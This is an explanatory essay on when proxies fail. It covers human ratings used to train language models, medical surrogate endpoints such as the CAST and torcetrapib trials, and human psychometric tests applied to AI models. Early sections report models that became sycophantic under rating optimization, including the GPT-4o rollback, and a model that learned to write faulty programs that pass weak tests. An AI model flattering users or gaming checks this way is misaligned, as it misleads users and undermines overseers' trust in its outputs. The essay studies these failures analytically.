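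There is some evidence that optimizing for ratings also improves truthfulness. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reported gains on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers later learned that automatic scoring had exaggerated these gains.

Sharma and colleagues provide a clearer test. They told a model to be sycophantic, had it write thousands of answers to each misconception, and used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best. The chosen answers were more truthful overall, which suggests the reward model's scores were related to the truth. But on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when an ideal judge chose from the same answers.

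### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company did not measure how much each change contributed.

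Before release, the update's results on OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user data. Its release process included no specific test for sycophancy.

Campbell and Fiske's distinction between traits and methods helps explain why the user trial gave false reassurance. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used to train the update. Any bias in the ratings towards agreeable answers would have raised both the reward and the trial results. The expert testers used a different method, so their doubts deserved more weight than their small number might suggest.

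It is harder to say whether the thumbs ratings were invalid from the start. They may accurately record whether an answer pleased someone at that moment, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a thumbs-up may never have shown that advice did someone good. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This suggests there was already a gap between the ratings and lasting benefit, and that optimization widened it. OpenAI published no figures comparing earlier ratings with later outcomes, so outsiders can't tell how wide the gap was before optimization.

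### Correcting or replacing the ratings

Public leaderboards rank models with votes much like the ones developers train on. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own requests, so they know what they wanted. But Wen and colleagues point out that these voters are usually anonymous and untrained, and may spend only a minute on a vote. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that people who judge answers to their own questions reward sycophancy more because they share the misconceptions in those questions.

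A leaderboard can adjust for style by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for differences in length and formatting. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which is a gap of 0.41 in log-odds. A's answers are usually longer, and across all the votes, this much extra length is estimated to add 0.3. The adjusted gap is 0.11, which corresponds to winning 53% of votes. This corrects only for the features included in the formula, so it misses a persuasive false argument of ordinary length. It can also overcorrect if the longer answers really were more useful.

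Another approach is to give raters a written rubric so that they all judge the same thing. *Omni-Reward* (2025) had three doctoral students in computer science compare answers using explicit criteria. The researchers discarded 23% of the examples because the criteria were invalid, then another 15% because the students' preferences conflicted. Criteria can settle what "helpful" means, but experts may still disagree about which answer meets them, and discarding those cases removes the difficult ones from the data.

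Asking people to rate each criterion separately doesn't guarantee that they judge each one independently. When Hosking and colleagues showed workers an answer to a different request, the workers marked it as less factually accurate, even though the mismatch didn't affect whether its facts were correct.

Tools can help raters check more. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 93% agreement for people who worked with language models and retrieved examples, compared with 81% for people working alone. Some of that increase could come from raters relying on the same tools, and the paper also reports that different language models had strong biases of their own.

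Where a computer can check an answer, developers don't need ratings. They can run a program on a set of tests or put a proof through a proof checker. The model then has no rater to persuade, but a check that covers too little is still invalid, in much the same way as a hurried rater's judgment. The programming half of Wen and colleagues' experiment shows this. The reward was automatic, but to imitate human raters, the researchers used only the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed simple tests.

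### The answer depends on the task

These studies support different verdicts for different tasks.

| What the rater judges | Did ratings track the goal before optimization? | What optimization can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and clarity | Yes, if the goal is to please people like the raters | Exaggerate minor tastes, such as a liking for length |
| Facts the rater knows or will look up | Mostly | Improve truthfulness |
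| Facts the rater could check but doesn't | Weakly, and confident wording can reverse the ranking | Reward confidence |
| A program, in ten minutes | Moderately | Produce faulty programs that pass the rater's tests |
| An argument about a long text, in three minutes | Barely | Make raters worse than chance |
| Personal advice | Unknown for lasting benefit | Encourage flattery |
| Contested questions of value | Only for raters with a stable view | Fit the model to the wording of the question |

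A typical preference dataset mixes several of these tasks, and the reward model gives every answer the same kind of score. If most comparisons are easy to judge, the reward model can predict people's choices well overall and still be a poor guide to correctness on difficult questions, where users are least able to check the answers.

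## Were failed surrogate endpoints in medicine invalid, or did treatment break them?

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how well thumbs-up ratings tracked lasting benefit before the company trained on them. Medicine has better records. Doctors can nearly always determine whether a patient has died, and a randomized trial can measure both the proxy and the goal in the same people, some of whom take a drug that changes the proxy.

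The proxies in such trials are often *surrogate endpoints*, laboratory values or signs that stand in for an outcome patients care about. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, describe those outcomes as how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". Surrogates save time and money. If a drug lowers the yearly death rate from 4% to 3%, a trial needs about 5,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the drug also lowers blood pressure by half a standard deviation, a trial needs only about 64 patients in each group to have the same chance of detecting that change, and it may take only weeks. The smaller trial is useful only if the change in blood pressure is a good guide to the change in deaths.

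### Fewer extra heartbeats, more deaths

A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and its electrical system. Many survivors then have extra beats, in which a lower chamber contracts too early. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* retells the reasoning that led doctors to suppress these beats with drugs. An extra beat can set off ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, so doctors expected fewer extra beats to mean fewer sudden deaths. The statistics seemed to support this, because survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly.

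The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the beats saved lives. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a registry entry, 27 centres began assigning patients in June 1987 and planned to include 4,400. The trial worked as follows:

1. The centres recruited people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour and had few or no symptoms from them.
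2. Each patient openly tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine, to see whether one of these drugs suppressed the beats. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this stage, and a drug had worked for 1,727 of them.
3. The researchers randomly assigned only those 1,727 to an active drug or a placebo. Of these, 1,455 were in the comparison of encainide and flecainide with placebo.

The investigators published their first results in *Preliminary report* (1989), after an average follow-up of ten months. A fuller count followed in 1991.

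| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, 1989 report | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| All deaths | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Patients, 1991 report | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from all other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

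The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. The surrogate had improved, but patients on the drugs died at about two and a half times the rate of those on placebo. Every patient had already responded to a drug, so the treatment is unlikely to have failed because it didn't suppress the beats.

Non-fatal events, including heart attacks and heart failure, were about equally common in both groups. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* describes the pattern as similar rates of events but more deaths from them. The 1991 report could not identify the mechanism. Safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new arrhythmias, especially in people with heart disease.

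The trial of moricizine continued and also had poor results. In a second phase, 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest during their first two weeks on the drug, compared with 3 of 660 on placebo or no treatment. In the long-term comparison, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest because of an arrhythmia.

Philosophers of medicine often use CAST to argue that doctors should trust trial statistics over reasoning about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses Holman's objection that CAST is instead a case of massive bias from drug-company sponsorship. Such bias may help explain why doctors trusted the surrogate for so long, but it has little bearing on whether the surrogate worked.

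### Better cholesterol, more deaths

People with more HDL, often called good cholesterol, tend to have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood, and also lowers LDL, or bad cholesterol. The American College of Cardiology's summary *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) describes the large trial that ended the drug's development. In the trial, 7,533 high-risk patients received torcetrapib with atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and 7,534 others received atorvastatin with a placebo.

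| After 12 months, or by the end of the trial | Torcetrapib | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Change in HDL (mg/dl) | +34.2 | +0.5 |
| Change in LDL (mg/dl) | −21.5 | +0.9 |
| Change in systolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | +5.4 | +0.9 |
| Patients with a major cardiovascular event | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Patients who died | 1.2% | 0.8% |

The researchers planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years but stopped after a median of 550 days because of the extra events on torcetrapib. In a later analysis, patients whose systolic blood pressure rose by more than 2.5 mm Hg died less often (0.9%) than the rest (1.5%), so raised blood pressure, the most obvious explanation, did not seem to account for the deaths. The drug also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. The investigators thought this might have contributed, but they could not rule out that blocking the protein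 was itself harmful.

### Where the surrogate sits

*Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes several causal structures that can make a surrogate fail. In one, the surrogate is not on the causal path from disease to outcome. For example, heart damage might cause both extra beats and death, without the beats contributing to the death. Suppressing the beats would then not help the patient survive.

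In another causal structure, the disease harms patients by several paths and the surrogate lies on only one. A drug that acts on that path alone will do some good, but less than the original correlation suggested, because in untreated patients a bad surrogate value was also a sign of harm by the other paths. A drug may also work by a path that the surrogate misses, and a trial that relies on the surrogate could then reject a useful treatment.

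A drug can also have effects that bypass both the surrogate and the disease. If the drug is toxic in some unrelated way, the surrogate may wrongly predict its effect on survival, even when the surrogate lies on the only path from disease to death.

| Causal structure | As a guide to treatment |
|---|---|
| Surrogate off the causal path | Invalid from the start, though it may still predict who will die |
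| Surrogate on one of several paths | Both: incomplete from the start, and treatment weakens its link to the other paths |
| Drug with effects that bypass the surrogate | Broken by this intervention, and possibly sound for other drugs |

If a surrogate is off the causal path, that can explain why a drug doesn't help patients, but not why it kills them. The extra deaths in CAST and the torcetrapib trial therefore point to drug effects that bypassed the surrogates. The surrogates could still have been invalid, since they might have been off the causal path as well.

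Other drugs help show whether HDL itself was a poor target. Dalcetrapib and evacetrapib block the same protein as torcetrapib and raised HDL without raising mortality, but neither prevented heart attacks. Anacetrapib prevented some, though it also lowered LDL, so its success is weak evidence that raising HDL helps. It looks as if torcetrapib had a harmful side effect and HDL was also a poor target. The evidence on extra heartbeats is weaker, because all three drugs in CAST turned out to be dangerous to some degree.

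### How a helpful-looking drug can kill

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, gave the name *surrogate paradox* to cases where a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Others use the term when the surrogate is only associated with the outcome. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), VanderWeele showed in 2013 that such an association does not generally guarantee that a treatment affects the surrogate and the outcome in the same direction.

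In a hypothetical group of 1,000 untreated patients, 500 have frequent extra heartbeats and a 6% chance of dying within a year, and the other 500 have a 2% chance. A drug then reduces the number with frequent extra heartbeats from 500 to 100. We can't tell from the untreated patients alone how the drug would affect the number of deaths.

| Invented figures, 1,000 patients in each row | Patients with frequent beats | Death rate, frequent beats | Death rate, few beats | Deaths |
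|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 500 | 6% | 2% | 40 |
| Treated: the beats cause the added risk | 100 | 6% | 2% | 24 |
| Treated: the beats are only a sign of a damaged heart | 100 | 6% | 3.8% | 40 |
| Treated: the beats cause the added risk, but the drug adds 4 points to everyone's risk | 100 | 10% | 6% | 64 |

In the last row, which shows the paradox, the drug prevents 16 deaths by suppressing extra beats but causes 40 by other means. In every row, patients with frequent extra beats die more often than those without, so a doctor looking only at treated patients would still find the correlation that made the surrogate attractive. The drug would have prevented more deaths than it caused if its other effects had added less than 1.6 percentage points to everyone's risk of death, but the count of extra beats would have been the same.

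The paradox can occur without a harmful side effect. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that it can occur even when the surrogate has a beneficial causal effect on the outcome on average. Suppose 100 people have high blood pressure. In 60 frail patients, controlling it raises the risk of death from 10% to 15%, perhaps because they faint and fall. In the other 40, it lowers the risk from 30% to 10%. Controlling everyone's blood pressure would prevent eight deaths and cause three. But a drug that controls blood pressure only in the frail patients would cause three deaths and prevent none.

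### Testing a surrogate

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition in the year CAST stopped its first two drugs. A measure is a surrogate for an outcome if a test for no difference between treatments on the measure is also a valid test for no difference on the outcome. To make this workable, Prentice gave two conditions. Write λ for the risk of death at time t, S for the history of the surrogate up to then, and x for the treatment:

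- λ(t; S, x) = λ(t; S). Once the surrogate's history is known, the treatment tells us nothing more about the risk.
- λ(t; S) ≠ λ(t). The surrogate does tell us something about the risk.

The condition on treatment is the hard one to meet. It fails in the last row of the table, where patients with few beats die at a rate of 6% if they take the drug and 2% if they don't. It also fails in the row where the beats are only a sign of damage, where the rates are 3.8% and 2%. The drug in that row harms nobody, though the difference could easily lead someone to suspect that it is toxic. The rates differ because the drug moved 400 people with damaged hearts into the group with few beats. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* makes the general point that comparing patients with the same surrogate value is not equivalent to fixing the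 surrogate by experiment, because the surrogate and the outcome may share causes.

Prentice's discussion of breast-cancer screening shows how hard the conditions are to meet in practice. A trial might count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" would then have to meet two conflicting requirements. It would have to be broad enough that cancers outside it carried almost no risk of death, yet narrow enough that women diagnosed with advanced cancer had the same prospects whether or not they had attended screening.

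Molenberghs (2002) notes that the working conditions are equivalent to Prentice's definition only for binary outcomes. Testing the conditions also requires the outcome data that the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. And a trial that finds no remaining effect of treatment after adjusting for the surrogate may just have been too small to detect one.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives less demanding conditions that rule out the paradox without requiring the surrogate to account for the whole effect. Patients with better surrogate values must do better in both the treated and untreated groups, the treatment must improve the surrogate across its whole range, and treated patients must do better than untreated patients with the same surrogate value. The toxic drug in the table fails the last condition, which a researcher could not have discovered by counting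 extra beats alone.

Researchers can avoid relying on a single trial by collecting many. For each one they calculate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome, then see how well the first predicts the second. This is a different quantity from the correlation between individual patients, because benefit is a difference between treated and untreated groups, as *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* stresses. In the method of Daniels and Hughes, researchers fit a line:

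effect on outcome = intercept + slope × effect on surrogate + remaining variation.

A perfect surrogate has an intercept of zero, so a drug that leaves the surrogate unchanged has no effect on the patient's outcome. It also has a nonzero slope and no remaining variation. Even a perfect fit describes only the drugs in the trials, and Alonso argues that statistics can never establish a surrogate without clinical and biological evidence.

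### Surrogates that held up, and some that might

HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, is a successful surrogate endpoint. The virus causes the disease, and the drugs attack the virus. In trials in the 1990s, drug combinations that lowered viral load further also delayed AIDS and death, and regulators now accept suppression of the virus as evidence that a new HIV drug works. The count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, was a less reliable surrogate. In the Concorde trial, reported in 1994, patients who started zidovudine early kept higher counts but did not live longer than those who waited.

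Cancer trials often measure *progression-free survival*, the time until a patient's tumour grows or the patient dies, instead of overall survival. Both measures count some of the same deaths, so some correlation is expected. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* describes how a German institute judges surrogates by their correlation with the final outcome across trials. The institute treats a surrogate as highly reliable if the whole 95% confidence interval for the correlation lies at or above 0.85, invalid if the whole interval lies at or below 0.70, and uncertain otherwise.

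Two recent analyses leave it uncertain how well progression-free survival predicts overall survival. *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer* found a correlation of 0.80 (interval 0.64 to 0.91) between the two across 18 trials in patients whose cancer had spread to only a few places. A treatment for these patients would need to cut the rate of progression or death by about 21% before one could expect any gain in overall survival. *Heterogeneity of progression-free survival surrogacy by sex in randomized trials testing immunotherapy* covered 20 lung-cancer trials. Effects on progression accounted for 77% of the variation in effects on survival among men but only 31% among women. The trials included far fewer women (3,008, against 7,528 men) and the intervals overlap slightly, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

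Records of approved drugs are less encouraging. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit* cites a review in which only 14% of cancer approvals based on surrogates later showed longer survival. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* counted 28 trials behind US approvals that had a surrogate as their main outcome. Survival was longer in 11, and significantly so in seven. These figures probably make the surrogates look worse than they are. A trial large enough to detect slower tumour growth may be too small to detect longer survival. Patients in the control group also often switch to the new drug once their tumours grow, which narrows the difference in survival.

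Over two decades, most adult cancer approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were regular approvals for expanded uses that rested on surrogates, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. The accelerated route, which requires a company to confirm the benefit afterwards, was less common. The FDA does not always accept a surrogate as sufficient evidence. In November 2026, it declined to approve ivonescimab for a group of lung-cancer patients, according to OncLive's *FDA Issues CRL to Ivonescimab Plus Chemo* (2026). In a trial of 438 people, the drug had delayed progression but had not significantly lengthened survival, and the agency concluded that the delay alone did not justify the risks.

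In Alzheimer's disease, the disputed surrogate is amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The FDA approved aducanumab because it cleared amyloid. At the time, a small study had linked amyloid levels to cognition, but nobody had shown that drugs that cleared more amyloid helped patients more. *Evaluating amyloid-beta as a surrogate endpoint in trials of anti-amyloid-beta drugs* (Ren, Singh and colleagues, 2025) has since combined 23 trials of seven such drugs. For one 18-point clinical scale, the fitted line had an intercept of −0.03, a slope of 1.41 and a remaining variance of 0.02, which is close to what Daniels and Hughes ask for. By this line, a drug that lowers amyloid by 0.3 units on a brain scan, relative to placebo, should reduce decline by about 0.45 points.

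But the relationship was weak on a second clinical scale, and there was no good evidence for it on a third. It was also very uncertain within single drugs. For lecanemab, the slope was 2.09, with an interval from −1.48 to 5.54. Using data from the other drugs narrowed the interval to between 0.16 and 3.17, but this assumes the drugs are similar in the relevant way. The uncertainty could come from having few trials per drug, or from a relationship that holds mainly between drugs rather than within each one. Amyloid scans also don't measure the brain swelling and bleeding that these drugs sometimes cause, so even a good fit would leave out some of what matters to patients.

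### Was the extra beat ever evidence about the drug?

CAST can reasonably be called a Goodhart failure. Extra heartbeats predicted death in untreated patients, but that relationship stopped being reliable when doctors used it to choose a treatment, as in causal Goodhart. A cardiologist who only wants to identify high-risk patients can still learn something from extra beats, so it seems odd to say they were never a useful sign.

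However, doctors prescribed encainide to reduce deaths, not to predict them, and there was no earlier period when the surrogate had worked for that purpose. *Preliminary report* states in its opening sentence that extra beats were a known risk factor, but that it was unknown whether drugs against them reduced the risk. Prentice likewise defines a surrogate relative to the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a suitable surrogate for comparing two drugs that lower it, but is unlikely to be one for comparing two cholesterol drugs.

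One might object that this leaves no cases of causal Goodhart, since every case involves an intervention and someone can always say that the proxy had never been valid for that intervention. The torcetrapib trial suggests an answer, because the drug broke LDL as a guide to treatment after it had worked for other drugs, while HDL may never have been a sound guide. Trials of statins had already shown that lowering LDL with those drugs went with fewer heart attacks, but when torcetrapib lowered LDL, patients did worse. HDL's record was more ambiguous. In the VA-HIT trial of 1999, the drug gemfibrozil raised HDL, left LDL unchanged and reduced coronary events. But it also lowered triglycerides, another kind of fat in the blood, so the trial could not show that the rise in HDL was what helped.

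By that standard, there was even less evidence for extra beats than for HDL. No trial had shown that suppressing them saved lives, and testing moricizine did not show it either. Extra beats were a valid warning sign but probably an invalid target from the start. Some doubt remains about drugs that nobody has tested this way. If a harmless drug suppressed the beats and patients lived longer, extra beats would be a valid surrogate for that drug, but they would still have been an invalid one for encainide and flecainide. Prescribing those two drugs to fewer patients would have reduced deaths without making the surrogate any better at predicting them.

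## Is a proxy valid in itself, or only over the situations where it was checked?

Whether extra heartbeats were a valid surrogate depended on which patients and treatments a doctor had in mind. A relativist about validity holds that every judgment of validity depends on which cases are chosen. A correlation summarizes a particular set of cases, so a different set can give a different correlation even if no single case has changed. On this view, "the proxy never tracked the goal" means "the proxy did not track the goal over the range that mattered".

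This applies even to Test B, the reading test that pupils can pass without the passage. Its scores are unrelated to comprehension among the school's eleven-year-olds, because nearly all of them get the answers right by picking the longest option. If the school added a class of five-year-olds who cannot read and mark answers at random, the scores would correlate with comprehension, because the five-year-olds would be at the bottom on both. But the school wanted to compare eleven-year-olds with each other, and Test B was useless for that.

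The *checked range* of a proxy is the population and conditions in which somebody observed its relation to the goal. The base policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking serves the same purpose. A proxy that fails outside its checked range may look like extremal Goodhart or like a proxy that was invalid from the start. To tell which, we need to know where the checked range ended and what led to the proxy's use beyond it.

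| What carried Test A, the vocabulary quiz, beyond its checked range | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Teachers drilled the words until scores were higher than any the school had seen before | Goodhart failure |
| The school gave the quiz to new arrivals who read well in another language | Invalid from the start for that use |
| A popular television series happened to teach half the words | Neither: the quiz went out of date |

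### When the sample is too narrow

A proxy can also look worse than it is when it is checked over only a narrow range. Suppose a university admits students by an entrance exam and later compares their exam scores with their degree results. It has no degree results for the applicants it rejected, so the comparison covers only part of the range of exam scores. Statisticians call this *range restriction*, and its effect is easy to calculate.

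Let r be the correlation among all applicants, with both quantities in standard deviations. Let u be the spread of exam scores among admitted students divided by the spread among all applicants.

1. The slope stays the same. An extra standard deviation on the exam still goes with an extra r standard deviations in degree results.
2. The variation in results that the exam doesn't predict also stays the same, at 1 − r².
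3. The variation that the exam does predict shrinks from r² to r²u², because exam scores now vary less.
4. The correlation among admitted students is therefore ru ÷ √(r²u² + 1 − r²).

If r is 0.5 and the admitted students' scores are half as spread out, the correlation is 0.25 ÷ √0.8125, or about 0.28. With 30 students, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the university could easily conclude that a sound exam was worthless. Leading AI models often have similar scores on a benchmark, which may partly explain weak correlations among them.

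The university can run the formula backwards to recover the 0.5, but only by assuming that the straight line and the even scatter continue among the applicants it never observed. Extremal Goodhart describes how this kind of assumption can fail. Range restriction can't explain every poor result. Under the formula's assumptions, it can weaken a correlation but can't reverse it, and a correlation of zero stays at zero.

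### When the sample mixes groups

A broad sample can make a bad proxy look good. In this invented example, a school uses the minutes pupils spend on reading homework as a proxy for how well they read. The older class reads better and also gets more homework, so across both classes, more minutes can go with better reading. But within each class, weaker readers tend to take longer over the same pages.

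| Pupil | Class | Minutes a day | Reading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Younger | 10 | 26 |
| Ben | Younger | 15 | 30 |
| Cara | Younger | 20 | 19 |
| Dev | Older | 30 | 56 |
| Ella | Older | 35 | 60 |
| Finn | Older | 40 | 49 |

The correlation is 0.82 across all six pupils but −0.63 within each class. A head teacher who picks the pupil with the most minutes gets Finn, who reads better than the school's average of 40, but a class teacher who uses the same rule gets the worst reader in the class.

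Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It is worse than the problem with shoe size, which is merely useless to a class teacher. The same reversal could occur when researchers check an AI benchmark on models of very different sizes and a buyer then uses it to choose between two large ones. The buyer is still within the range of scores the researchers sampled, so a description of where a proxy was checked should include the mix of cases as well as the highest and lowest scores.

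### The taste for sugar

Garrabrant's 2017 blog post on the four types of Goodhart failure gives the human taste for sugar as an example of the extremal type. Sugar was scarce when the taste evolved, and eating it was correlated with better nutrition and survival. People have since become much better at obtaining sugar and now eat enough to harm themselves.

A commenter objected that sweetness was a working proxy for calories, since a modern snack cake would have benefited our ancestors. In the commenter's view, evolution produced an open-ended liking for something that is good only up to a point, which is a mistaken model of reality rather than a hacked proxy. The commenter wanted to reserve "Goodhart" for cases where the signal no longer indicates the thing it stands for within the familiar range, as with artificial sweeteners, which taste sweet but provide almost no calories.

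Garrabrant replied that he had meant sugar as a proxy for what is good for a person. Much of the disagreement comes from what the proxy is meant to track. Sweetness still works as a proxy for calories, since a snack cake is both sweet and full of calories, but it fails as a proxy for health once sugar is plentiful.

He also offered a test for the remaining cases. He agreed that a mismatch between the old and new environments isn't always a Goodhart failure, but said it is one if the environments differ because the proxy has become large through someone optimizing for it. In that case, he wrote, "the optimization causes the failure of the proxy". Sugar counts as a Goodhart failure by this test, since people filled their shops with it because they like it.

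The test works well for the table above. Drilling passes it, while the new arrivals and the television series do not. It is harder to apply if the proxy's user planned to optimize strongly from the start. A company that builds a reward model to train an assistant always intended to go beyond the range of ordinary answers. If the reward model fails there, optimization caused the failure, so it counts as a Goodhart failure under Garrabrant's test. But the reward model was also never valid over the range the company needed. Both descriptions are true, but the second is more useful before training starts, because the company can use it to identify which answers it still has to check.

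### Giving human tests to language models

People regularly give language models school exams and personality questionnaires validated only on humans. A proxy can therefore be used far outside the range where it was checked, without any optimization.

An exam that covers only some of the relevant skills can be a poor proxy when given to a new group, even if every question is sound. If the tested and untested skills are correlated in people but not in models, a good score is much weaker evidence of overall ability for a model than for a person.

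Psychologists check whether a test works the same way in different groups by looking for *measurement invariance*. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* explains that this requires people with the same level of a trait to have the same probability of giving any particular answer, whatever their group. An individual question that doesn't meet this condition shows *differential item functioning*. For example, a question about a cricket report may be easier for pupils who play cricket than for others who read equally well.

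Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) define invariance formally in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. Write X for the answers, ξ for the trait and g for the group. Invariance means that F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), so once we know the trait, knowing the group doesn't help us predict the answers. Prentice's condition for a surrogate endpoint has the same form, with the treatment in place of the group.

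In practice, researchers usually assume that the answer to each question equals α + λξ plus an error, then compare the groups in stages:

- *Configural* invariance means that the same questions belong together in both groups.
- *Metric* invariance means that each question also has the same λ, its *loading*. A given difference in the trait then produces the same difference in answers.
- *Scalar* invariance means that α is the same too. Without it, one group can score higher on average with no more of the trait.

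Sühr and colleagues compared how strongly the personality item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" loaded on open-mindedness in people and in GPT-4. The standardized loading was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4, so open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in people's answers and 6% of the variation in the model's.

Range restriction could account for some of this gap. If open-mindedness varied only about a third as much across the runs as it does across people, the formula above would turn 0.60 into 0.25 with no change in the underlying slope. Repeated runs of one model may well vary that little, since GPT-4 answered 18 of the questionnaire's 60 items the same way every time. But Sühr and colleagues cite earlier experiments that created more variation, such as by having the model play different characters, and these did not find invariance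 either.

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave models information about real people and had them answer a personality questionnaire as those people would. One model, Gemma-4-31B-it, grouped the questions into the expected five traits however much information it received. But no comparison between people and their digital twins reached metric invariance, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024), the models' answers had so little structure that the researchers could not run the formal comparison.

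### Equal ability, different questions

Exams raise the same problem. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compared students with six chatbots on a 22-question chemistry test and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam. Each chatbot took each test 20 times. For every question, the researchers measured ability by the score on all the other questions, then looked for differences between students and chatbots of equal ability.

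The more reliable method flagged ten questions on each test. As a check, the researchers reran it 50 times with random groups of students in place of the chatbots. On the entrance exam, it flagged nothing. On the chemistry test, it raised frequent false alarms for three questions, including one of the original ten.

The average chemistry scores hide these differences. Students got 71% right and the chatbots 76%.

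| Chemistry question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (interpreting a diagram of particles) | 92% | 48% |
| 14 (a calculation with several steps) | 83% | 46% |
| 16 (tracking a solution through several changes) | 43% | 92% |
| 19 (identifying which substance gains electrons) | 37% | 80% |

A teacher can infer from a student's high score that the student can probably read a simple diagram, but the same score from a chatbot doesn't support that inference. The evidence covers only six chatbots, and scores from 20 runs of one chatbot are much less informative than scores from 20 students. Zeinfeld and colleagues also warn that the newer models may have seen some of the questions in training.

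Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, tested whether questions that are hard for people are also hard for 18 models. Agreement was best on reading questions for lower-intermediate learners of English, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.56. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, several models were more confident of the right answer when the question was harder for children. Asking models to imitate people doesn't remove such differences. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a model playing human characters gave unusually predictable answers to 12 of 14 questions and treated the other two, about scanning for malware, as far harder than people do.

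### Self-descriptions and behaviour

A score that fails an invariance test doesn't mean the same for models as for people, but it could still be informative about models. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* They gave 17 models human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality and compared the results with the models' behaviour. For sexism, they counted stereotyped words in reference letters the models wrote for men and women. For racism, they compared the neighbourhoods the models recommended to Black and white users.

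The questionnaires related to one another much as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.47. But each score correlated negatively with the matching behaviour. As in Campbell and Fiske's examples, measures that shared a method agreed with each other and disagreed with measures that used a different one. The method mattered, because reversing the order of the answer options changed many answers, and one small model gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items.

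Each behaviour was only one proxy for a broad attitude, so a negative correlation might partly reflect a poor choice of task. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used a wider set of behaviours and wrote new questions about things language models do, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers. The answers of 25 models formed five highly consistent traits, but the models' self-descriptions correlated only 0.09 on average with human ratings of their behaviour. The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40, and was −0.14 for caution. Because the questions were written for language models, borrowing tests designed for humans can't fully explain the gap between self-description and behaviour.

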